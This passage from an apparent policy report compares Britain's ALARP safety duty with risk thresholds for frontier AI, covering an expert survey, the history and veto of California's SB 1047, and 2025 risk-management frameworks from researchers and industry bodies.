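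The calculation also shows how much testing it takes to establish that a failure is rare. The most serious flaw is "lack of penetration", where the weld metal does not fill the full depth of the joint. The model recognised it in all 60 images that contained it, but the statistical method that Di Francesco and colleagues use still leaves a 1 in 64 chance that the model passes such a weld as sound. With an average failure cost of £97,500, that chance adds about £1,500 per image, which makes the model alone more expensive than the inspector, at £4,502 against £3,350. If the model had recognised 600 flaws out of 600, the same method would put its cost at about £3,160, less than the inspector's.

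More testing can therefore be worth paying for. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107 for a project with 100 images showing this flaw. They say the risk from the model is ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth.

That is an ordinary cost-benefit test. Despite its title, the paper uses a different standard from the British duty, because it defines ALARP as reducing risk until going further is "disproportionate" rather than "grossly disproportionate". Under the British duty, an operator might have to keep testing after the cost had passed £5,107. How far past would depend on how much of that sum represents danger to people, because HSE would not apply a disproportion factor to the operator's own savings on repairs.

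The paper also recommends that safety auditors check that the operator has documented which decisions depend on the model, measured its errors as probabilities, tested it in proportion to the danger, assigned responsibility for it, and recorded why further risk reduction would be disproportionate. A frontier developer would have trouble documenting which decisions depend on its model, because it cannot list the decisions that users of a general-purpose model will make, whereas the operator of the weld model knows that the output leads either to a repair or to no repair. The developer also has no set of known catastrophes to test against that would be equivalent to the 60 flawed welds.

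### What experts thought of the two limits

In autumn 2024 Schuett and colleagues asked experts about thresholds for advanced AI, and about ALARP in particular. They invited 379 people, most from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and 114 to 120 people answered each question about the number of thresholds.

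| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a limit below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between these limits, companies should keep risk ALARP | 0.90 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| There should be two tiers, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk | 0.02 |
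| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

The ALARP statement included the gross disproportion test, so the participants supported each part of the British framework. Yet they were neutral about two tiers of thresholds, which that framework uses. Some may have wanted more tiers, while almost a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed and about 9 per cent said they did not know. Participants supported a middle tier more than they supported any particular number of limits.

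The survey does not show that experts prefer ALARP to an ordinary cost-benefit test, because respondents did not have to choose between them and the survey did not mention what a safeguard might cost. It is easier to agree that companies should adopt every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit than to agree that they should spend ten times the benefit. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

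The participants gave almost equal, moderate support to setting risk thresholds from expert opinion (0.63), the limits of other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from what people tolerate in daily life (−0.02). They also agreed that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82), so their support for using those limits was at best qualified.

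The participants' answers differ from the advice in Koessler and colleagues' paper, although Schuett worked on both. The paper treats setting capability thresholds as the main purpose of risk thresholds, but participants rated this use 0.56, compared with 1.22 for using them to inform deployment decisions. Private-sector participants were slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk (−0.08), while the other participants supported it (0.70).

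The participants also split over whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model. The mean rating was exactly 0.00 for the statement that it should not, "due to the unreliability of current risk estimation methods". Yet they clearly agreed that the lack of reliable methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.23). Some of them must have accepted that the estimates are poor and still wanted a strict rule, or at least not seen poor estimates as a reason to reject one. This position is defensible, because a limit gives little protection if a company may set it aside whenever the estimate is doubtful. The participants also strongly agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below their thresholds (1.44).

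That distrust also shows in their views on who should set thresholds. The statement that companies alone should do so, which is roughly what happened after Seoul, got the lowest score in the survey (−1.43). But participants also opposed governments alone setting them (−0.42), whereas Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Participants favoured panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

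They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. They agreed that a company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should prepare a safety case (0.97), and agreed somewhat more strongly that it should be required to add safeguards (1.23) and notify an independent public body (1.16).

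## 2024: reasonable care and unreasonable risk in California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it would have been law, and the state's Attorney General could have sued developers who broke it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that autumn.

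The final version of the bill used "reasonable care", the standard of American negligence law, which has no test of gross disproportion. No version adopted ALARP or offered it as an option.

### From a safety determination to reasonable care

Under the early, April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to consider before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about the model. According to *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, this meant a reasonable belief that the model would neither have a hazardous capability nor come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for possible changes to the model after training.

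A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had further duties, such as writing a safety and security protocol. The determination resembled the inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' work on safety cases, and it depended on what the model could do, so the cost of safeguards was irrelevant.

Later versions renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and softened the test. A marked-up text on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, replaces the requirement that the developer "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with a requirement to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacks one. In June, the California State Assembly's analysts set out amendments that removed the exemption, so that every covered model would be subject to the duties.

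"Reasonable assurance" remained a test of the developer's safety work. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) noted that the bill still required testing sufficient to provide that assurance against a catastrophe. The standard last changed in August, when the bill went through two more rounds of amendments (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*).

| Version | Test | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Positive safety determination, later the limited duty exemption | What the model could do |
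| Early summer 2024 | Reasonable assurance that the model would not cause a catastrophe | How confident the developer could be in the result |
| August 2024 | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | How the developer behaved, and how large the risk was |

The August change also shifted the burden of proof when evidence was missing. Before, a developer with no good evidence about its model could not give the required reasonable assurance. Under reasonable care, someone else would have to show that a careful developer would have done more.

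### The bill that reached the governor

Both houses passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), at the end of August. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the computation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise with inflation.

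"Critical harm" meant any of the following, if a covered model caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if its conduct would have been a serious enough crime for a human;
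- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not say how many deaths counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which made the bill's test partly one of marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues had left open whether the baseline for marginal risk should include existing AI models. SB 1047 excluded covered models from that baseline, so a developer could not defend a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's covered model gave the same one.

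Before training, the developer had to put in place a way to shut the model down, protect it against theft, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. The bill's duties began before training, earlier than the safety cases that the York engineers criticised for concentrating on the moment before release.

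A separate clause banned release, and almost any use beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause did not mention care, so on a literal reading even a developer that had been careful throughout would break the law by releasing a model whose risk was unreasonable. In this respect the ban resembled HSE's limit of tolerability, but it set no numerical limit. American tort law traditionally treats a risk as unreasonable when it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct, so a very useful model might be allowed a larger risk, whereas HSE's limit does not normally rise with usefulness.

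From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire a third-party auditor each year to check its compliance with all these duties. The June amendments had proposed starting audits in 2028. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and give the Attorney General the full report on request. A senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, including an assessment of the risk that following the protocol might not be enough.

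The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty from a developer that breached these duties only if the breach had caused death, injury, damage to property or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million and $30 million, small sums beside $500 million of damage. But the Attorney General could also claim damages, including punitive damages, and could ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred. The bill also set penalties that did not depend on harm, for retaliating against whistleblowers and for auditors and operators of large computing clusters that breached their own duties.

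### Negligence, the Hand formula and the T.J. Hooper

Under American negligence law, people harmed by someone else's carelessness can claim compensation. They must generally prove that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person or firm would take in the circumstances.

The best-known attempt to turn this into a formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand considered three quantities: the burden of the precaution (*B*), the probability of the accident (*P*) and the loss if it happened (*L*). The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution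 for which

B < P × L.

If a precaution only reduces the probability, then *P* is the size of the reduction. The formula is the ordinary cost-benefit test again.

Fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand had considered whether a firm can defend itself by showing that it followed its industry's custom. Two tugs without working radio receivers had missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but a court can still find the custom inadequate.

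SB 1047 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety and security protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still find every frontier developer careless if they all omitted an obvious safeguard. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reaches a similar result by distinguishing common practice from good practice.

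### The same numbers under two standards

Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance of enabling a cyberattack that does £1 billion of damage. The expected harm is £2 million. A £3 million precaution would remove the danger.

| | Hand formula | ALARP with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most the developer must spend | £2 million | £20 million |
| Is the £3 million precaution compulsory? | No | Yes |
| Probability above which it becomes compulsory | 0.3 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
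| Who must prove their case | Whoever sues the developer | The developer |

The last two rows reinforce each other. Suppose the evidence fits any probability between 0.01 and 1 per cent, and nobody can narrow the range. An Attorney General relying on the Hand formula would have to show that the true figure was probably above 0.3 per cent, while a developer under the British duty would have to show that it was probably below 0.03 per cent. Neither could do so, so the developer could omit the precaution under the Hand formula but would have to take it under the British duty.

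SB 1047 would have narrowed this gap somewhat, because its testing and record-keeping duties would have produced evidence that an ordinary claimant lacks. A developer that never investigated the danger could have breached those duties regardless of how likely the harm actually was.

In practice, juries seldom do such calculations. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, without using a formula. Scholars also dispute whether the Hand formula describes what courts do, and whether courts should trade one person's safety against another's expense. Hand himself wrote in 1949 that no one could put a number on any of his three quantities except the burden of care, and often not even on that. A jury shocked by a disaster might therefore require more precaution than the formula would, or even more than ALARP would. Still, the gross disproportion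 test requires British courts to favor safety in close cases, and American juries have no equivalent instruction.

### Objections to the standard

Several critics said that developers could not know what the bill required. In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla (2024) and the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face complained that the definition of "reasonable assurance" was open-ended. The bill said only that the term did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", which gave developers little guidance on what lesser degree of certainty it did require.

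Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, had made a similar complaint in June, writing that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and that the safety tests it called for had no benchmarks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This was a strong objection to reasonable assurance, which a developer could hardly give without reliable tests, but it is weaker against reasonable care. Courts regularly apply that standard to new technology, and a developer that used the best tests available would have a good defence even if those tests were poor.

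Other critics thought the bill demanded perfection. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* argued that the limited duty exemption would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. This overstated even the early text, since developers could forgo the exemption and accept the extra duties.

The move to reasonable care did not satisfy the trade associations. In a coalition letter of 23 August, CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, said that the amended bill still imposed "untenable liability risks on developers". Supporters replied that the liability was not new. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, developers already owed reasonable care under existing tort law, and the bill largely clarified what that meant for frontier models. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying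 So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, as saying that AI companies would face the same standards as the makers of nearly all other products.

The supporters were right about the reasonable care standard but understated the bill's other changes. A negligence claim normally requires an injury. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have acted before one occurred, and the ban on unreasonable risk would have applied even to developers who had not been careless.

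It was also unclear how far existing law held a developer responsible for a crime that somebody else committed with its model. In its July letter, Anthropic argued that a developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it, because it can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic contrasted this with a laptop manufacturer, which is not liable when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse.

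### Objections to the assessor

In a July letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. Its main worries were that, as the bill was then written, the state could sue developers for large penalties before any harm had occurred, and a new Frontier Model Division would issue guidance that developers had to consider. Anthropic thought that such an agency might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes. It added that its own safety policy had taken months to draft and was still ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product.

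Anthropic wanted the state to require developers to publish a protocol, punish them for lying about it, and otherwise let them decide its contents. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. This would have kept reasonable care as the standard but postponed most judgements about it until after a catastrophe. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred.

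The final bill was a compromise:

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Count the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Adopted this, with three other considerations |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Before harm, act only on missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Restricted penalties for breaches of the safety duties to actual harm or imminent threats, but allowed injunctions for any violation |
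| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Let them choose the safeguards, but prescribed what the protocol had to cover and required reasonable care |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept it |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It welcomed the published protocols and the link between their quality and a company's liability. Its remaining doubts were again mostly about those who would assess companies. It worried that auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care, and that the Attorney General might overreach in seeking injunctions.

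An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its protocol, and SB 1047 required protocols to be specific enough for that. But courts usually decide whether a company took reasonable care, and they do so after hearing both sides. The bill did not oblige developers to follow an auditor's recommendations, however, so a doubtful verdict from an auditor would have had no direct legal effect.

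OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of the same date and also objected to the assessor, but on different grounds. It argued that weapons and other national security risks belonged with federal agencies, which had the necessary expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It did not dispute reasonable care or the definition of critical harm. Wiener replied, in a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. This was nearly true, although OpenAI did object to giving the Attorney General and the new board a role. According to The Markup, Wiener had also told start-up founders that he had no confidence that the federal government would act. Anthropic agreed that the federal level might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would move in time.

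### Objections to regulating models at all

Some opponents objected to regulating model developers at all. In a joint letter, NetChoice (2024), a trade association, and its cosignatories asked for a veto and pointed out that nobody had yet used a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause a mass-casualty event. That was a fair reason to doubt how large the risk was, but a law meant to prevent catastrophes has to apply before the first one, and HSE does not accept a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of safety.

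Google's best-known complaint was also about the effect of regulation in general. The Markup quotes the company's warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". OpenAI likewise predicted that engineers and companies would leave. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would also apply to companies elsewhere that served Californians. He recalled hearing the same prediction before California passed its privacy law in 2018.

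Meta, which releases the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, had a more specific objection to duties on model developers. It feared that developers would stop releasing weights if the law held them responsible for everything others did with the code. Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". The bill's shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled, but its duty of reasonable care extended to copies, including some that other people had modified. A developer cannot add a safeguard to a copy on someone else's computer, so the developer of an open model would have had to take most of that care before release. Developers would face the same problem under Britain's duty.

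Supporters thought these risks were a reason to regulate early. Bengio and Hinton endorsed the bill, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI and accused it of recklessness, told the news site CalMatters that companies under commercial pressure should not "be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". Wiener said nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years.

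### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. His message does not mention reasonable care, unreasonable risk or the audits.

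Newsom objected to regulating models by their size, but he accepted regulation in principle. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing, provided it rested on evidence.

His first criticism identified a real gap. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold starting in 2027, but a model that cost $50 million to train would have remained exempt no matter how dangerous it was. The veto, however, left the larger models unregulated as well. The second criticism is weaker, because reasonable care varies with the danger. A developer whose model could not contribute to a critical harm would have needed few safeguards, although it would still have had to pay for the protocol and the yearly audit.

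Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, although a year earlier it had praised SB 1047 for letting companies decide the details of their safety protocols.

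## 2025: risk management frameworks from researchers and industry bodies

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. No law yet specified what the frameworks had to contain, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August. Researchers and an industry body offered advice instead. Under most of this advice, developers should set a limit in advance and keep each model below it, but need not reduce risk further. In this respect, the advice resembles the Seoul commitments more than ALARP.

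### From a risk tolerance to a test score

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed method in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Nearly all of them work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They object that companies' early frameworks never defined a tolerable level of risk, so risk could keep rising as models improved and safeguards fell behind.

Their method therefore begins with a *risk tolerance*, the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Ideally this is a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This figure is only an illustration, and it is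 lenient compared with the American aviation limit, which by their reckoning amounts to one catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

Nobody can observe a 10 per cent chance directly, so the developer next translates the tolerance into things it can measure. A *key risk indicator* is a measure of danger, usually the model's score on a test of some dangerous skill. A *key control indicator* is a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get round the model's safety training. The developer sets these in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching one.

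The developer finds the matching level by breaking the route to harm into steps and asking experts to estimate each. For example, it might ask which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points, then use those tasks as the test.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against the theft of model weights. The requirement is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year.

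They do not show the calculation behind the example, but assumed figures can illustrate it. If thieves who stole this model would have a 5 per cent chance of doing $500 million of damage within the year, the chance of theft must stay below 20 per cent to keep the overall chance of that damage below 1 per cent (5 per cent of 20 per cent).

| Security level | Yearly chance of theft | Yearly chance of $500 million in damage | Within the tolerance? |
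|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 2% | No |
| 3 | 15% | 0.75% | Yes |
| 4 | 2% | 0.1% | Yes |

A model that is better at hacking needs stronger protection. If the thieves' chance of success were 20 per cent, level 3 would leave a yearly risk of 3 per cent, and the developer would have to move to level 4. Fixing any two of tolerance, capability and protection determines the third. Campos and colleagues add that few effective safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer may have to limit what the model can do.

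If the developer cannot reach the required level of protection, it must pause development, however expensive the missing safeguard is. Cost matters earlier, in choosing the risk tolerance. In principle, regulators should set this tolerance through a democratic process. Until they do, developers should set and document their own, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

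The text contains neither "ALARP" nor "reasonably practicable", and it uses a different standard. In its example, the developer may stop at level 3. Under ALARP, the developer would have to consider level 4, which removes a further 0.65 percentage points of risk, worth $3.25 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 3, level 4 would be required at any cost up to $9.75 million.

Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a "budget" that developers may "spend" on different capabilities. A developer that found a cheap way to reduce the danger of cyberattacks could then build a model with riskier biological capabilities and stay within the tolerance. A British employer, by contrast, cannot leave a guard off one machine just because the machine next to it is unusually safe.

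The method also depends on numbers that nobody can yet estimate with confidence. Campos and colleagues concede that current techniques cannot rigorously show that the control indicators keep risk below the tolerance. If the true figure in the example were 15 per cent instead of 5 per cent, level 3 would leave a yearly risk of 2.25 per cent, more than twice the limit, but the developer would still judge the risk to be within it.

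They rely on people to catch such errors. A senior manager is responsible for each risk, and a chief risk officer challenges the managers' risk decisions without making any. Internal auditors report to the board, and outsiders review the tests and run their own. Most of the analysis should happen before the final training run, when no release deadline is near. SaferAI later included similar expectations in the 65 criteria of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

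### Limits with a margin of safety

The Berkeley paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Deepika Raman and four colleagues, also appeared in February 2025. It discusses in more detail where to set a limit when the estimates are poor, and covers a wider range of harms, including discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and argue that no benefit can justify failing to make "any and all reasonable efforts" to avoid them. This phrase is the closest their guidance on setting thresholds comes to the British duty. The guidance does not mention ALARP or specify when an effort stops being reasonable, so a developer could not tell from it whether a safeguard costing three times its benefit was compulsory. For risks that are substantial but not intolerable, Raman and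 colleagues want regulators to explain how to weigh risks against benefits.

The proposed limits are deliberately cautious. A developer should act when a model brings a "substantial" increase in danger, before the danger becomes "severe". For models whose weights anyone can download, the limit might be halfway to a human expert's ability. Some limits should ignore a model's guardrails, because users can bypass or remove nearly all of them. Under those limits, good safeguards could not bring a dangerously capable model back below its threshold, a possibility the Seoul commitments left open.

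Caution also affects how a developer interprets test results. In a hypothetical trial, a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 14, and the limit is 10. The model would pass if the developer looked only at the average, but Raman and colleagues would have the developer run a larger study because the interval extends above the limit. They think a small increase should prompt more testing and enough investment in safeguards to stop it from becoming substantial. They would not treat every detectable increase as intolerable, since that would penalize the developers who measure most carefully.

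The developer would have to prove its model safe with a safety case, and the state would need the expertise to assess it. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which almost 97 per cent of experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment as soon as a model breached a threshold.

The word "absolute" suits a biological weapon better than some of the other harms on the paper's list, such as misinformation and discrimination. Every society already has some of both, so limits on them have to be a matter of degree. The paper's sample threshold for misinformation refers to a reach rate of "x%" and engagement above "y%", with the numbers left for others to choose. The paper also acknowledges that crossing some thresholds should lead to more risk management rather than a halt.

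### Tiers and coloured lines

In June 2025, after a meeting of experts at Oxford, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposed sorting models into several tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", rather than using a single limit to decide whether a developer may release them. Developers would classify a model repeatedly, from before training until after release, and again if a new way around its safeguards appeared. They would put borderline models in the higher tier and use a wider margin for error where measurements were poor, and a still wider one in the upper tiers. Campos, Papadatos and Schuett all co-wrote the memo, so where it agrees with their earlier work, it is not independent support.

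The memo describes two ways to decide which safeguards a tier requires. Under a risk budget, the company may choose any safeguards from a menu, so long as together they bring the risk down to a socially acceptable level and an auditor or public report confirms it. For example, a new way of training the model to refuse requests might cost $500,000 and reduce by 10 per cent the dangerous help that users can extract. This approach rewards anyone who invents a cheaper safeguard. Alternatively, a regulator prescribes certain safeguards "regardless of cost". Caputo and colleagues think this might be better while the science is immature or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost and risk, and they suggest protection against the theft of model weights as a candidate. They consider the choice between the two approaches partly political and leave it open.

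ALARP lies between these two approaches. Unlike the budget, it would require a company to adopt a cheap and useful safeguard even after reaching the acceptable tier. It would also excuse the company from adopting a prescribed safeguard that costs a thousand times what it is worth, which the mandate would not. The memo does not mention ALARP or "reasonably practicable", and neither of its approaches includes a test of gross disproportion.

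Caputo and colleagues also consider letting a model's benefits "qualify even a high-risk system for release", which HSE's top band allows only for exceptional reasons. But they conclude that nobody can yet measure benefits well enough, such as how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, and that for now the tiers should deal only with harm.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote a Chinese framework from July 2025 that uses three zones. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a "yellow line" gives early warning and calls for stronger protection and more oversight before the developer proceeds. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on development or release. The idea had appeared in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), under which a model below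 the yellow line would need only basic testing.

Green, yellow and red resemble HSE's three bands, but HSE sets its boundaries by the yearly chance of death. One of the Chinese red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which describes what a model can do. In HSE's middle band, operators also have a continuing duty to justify every precaution they leave out. Crossing a yellow line requires a developer to do more, but the line alone doesn't specify how much more is enough.

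The laboratory applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas of risk. None of the models it tested crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The models dated from mid-2025, and the laboratory had helped set the lines, so the results show that a developer can apply the framework but not that the lines are in the right place. Concordia AI has since worked with the Chinese developer Z.AI on a framework for models with downloadable weights, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues published as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

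### The industry's position

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of frontier developers whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its papers are the closest thing the industry has to a collective position. Its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published three days before SaferAI's method, compares several kinds of threshold and calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise". The Forum gives much the same reasons as Koessler and colleagues, and likewise accepts that risk thresholds may become a better basis for decisions if reliable estimates become available.

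In a later report on its members' frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. A model with that capability must then meet a second, "acceptable" threshold for deployment or further training, based on the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Members mostly use adverbs to define this second threshold. One company requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and another requires them to "appropriately mitigate" it. Neither the brief nor the report mentions ALARP or "reasonably practicable".

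| Source | When is the remaining risk low enough? | Can cost excuse a safeguard? | Must reduction continue below the limit? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | When it is within a stated probability of a stated harm | Not if the risk would then exceed the limit | No | The board, auditors and outside evaluators |
| Raman and colleagues | When it is below a cautious limit that regulators have set | Only if the effort would not be "reasonable" | Partly: developers should invest before a small risk becomes substantial | The state, by reviewing a safety case |
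| Caputo and colleagues | When the model is in an acceptable tier | It can guide the company's choice, but cannot excuse a mandated safeguard | No | Auditors and governments |
| Frontier Model Forum | When the company judges its safeguards adequate | No stated rule | No | The company, with advice from outsiders |

Everyone listed in the table agrees that companies should not have the final say on how much risk the public bears. The researchers would have governments or regulators decide, informed by public deliberation. The Forum says the decision requires "inclusive public discourse" and "appropriate governance structures" but does not propose a regulator. Until such structures exist, its members decide for themselves.

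Campos and colleagues start by choosing a level of risk and work out from it which capabilities are too dangerous, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024. The Forum's members instead start by identifying a dangerous capability and then judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The industry can fairly object that the researchers' calculation is not yet reliable. But unless a developer states how much risk it is aiming for, nobody outside the company can show that it has exceeded that level.

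### Established standards and frontier practice

In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues published a catalogue of unsolved problems that compares frontier AI with older industries and deliberately offers no solutions. They note that IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, lists ALARP as one way to decide how much risk is tolerable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead.

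According to Ziosi and colleagues, safeguards based on capability thresholds are harder to justify and calibrate because the thresholds are not tied to a concrete accident. This would also make ALARP harder to apply. Weighing a safeguard against its cost requires a rough estimate of how much harm it prevents, and a threshold such as "the model can explain how to culture a pathogen" does not provide one.

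They are also doubtful about cost-benefit analysis, which works badly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can price. Planners for floods and climate change sometimes use "robust decision making" instead, testing each option against many possible futures with several measures of success. This would suit a developer that did not know whether the chance of an attack was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but it remains largely untested for frontier AI.

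### The argument over marginal risk

Developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to existing dangers. One argument for this is that withholding a model's answer protects nobody if a library book or a search engine gives the same answer. The same seems true if a competitor's model gives it.

The Frontier Model Forum adds a commercial argument against a fixed baseline. Competitors with weaker safeguards could overtake a developer that permanently set its limit by the state of the world in 2023, and the developer might be unable to keep to that limit without a standard that bound the whole industry. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes in danger that are unrelated to AI.

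The objection is that the baseline moves. Ziosi and colleagues, citing Alaga and Chen (2025), warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises unnoticed because each new model is compared with a world that previous models have already made more dangerous. For example, the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack might be 1 per cent before any frontier models exist. Each new model might then add 0.1 percentage points, while every company refuses to release a model that adds more than 0.2.

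| Model released | Total yearly chance of an attack | Added since the previous model | Added since the beginning |
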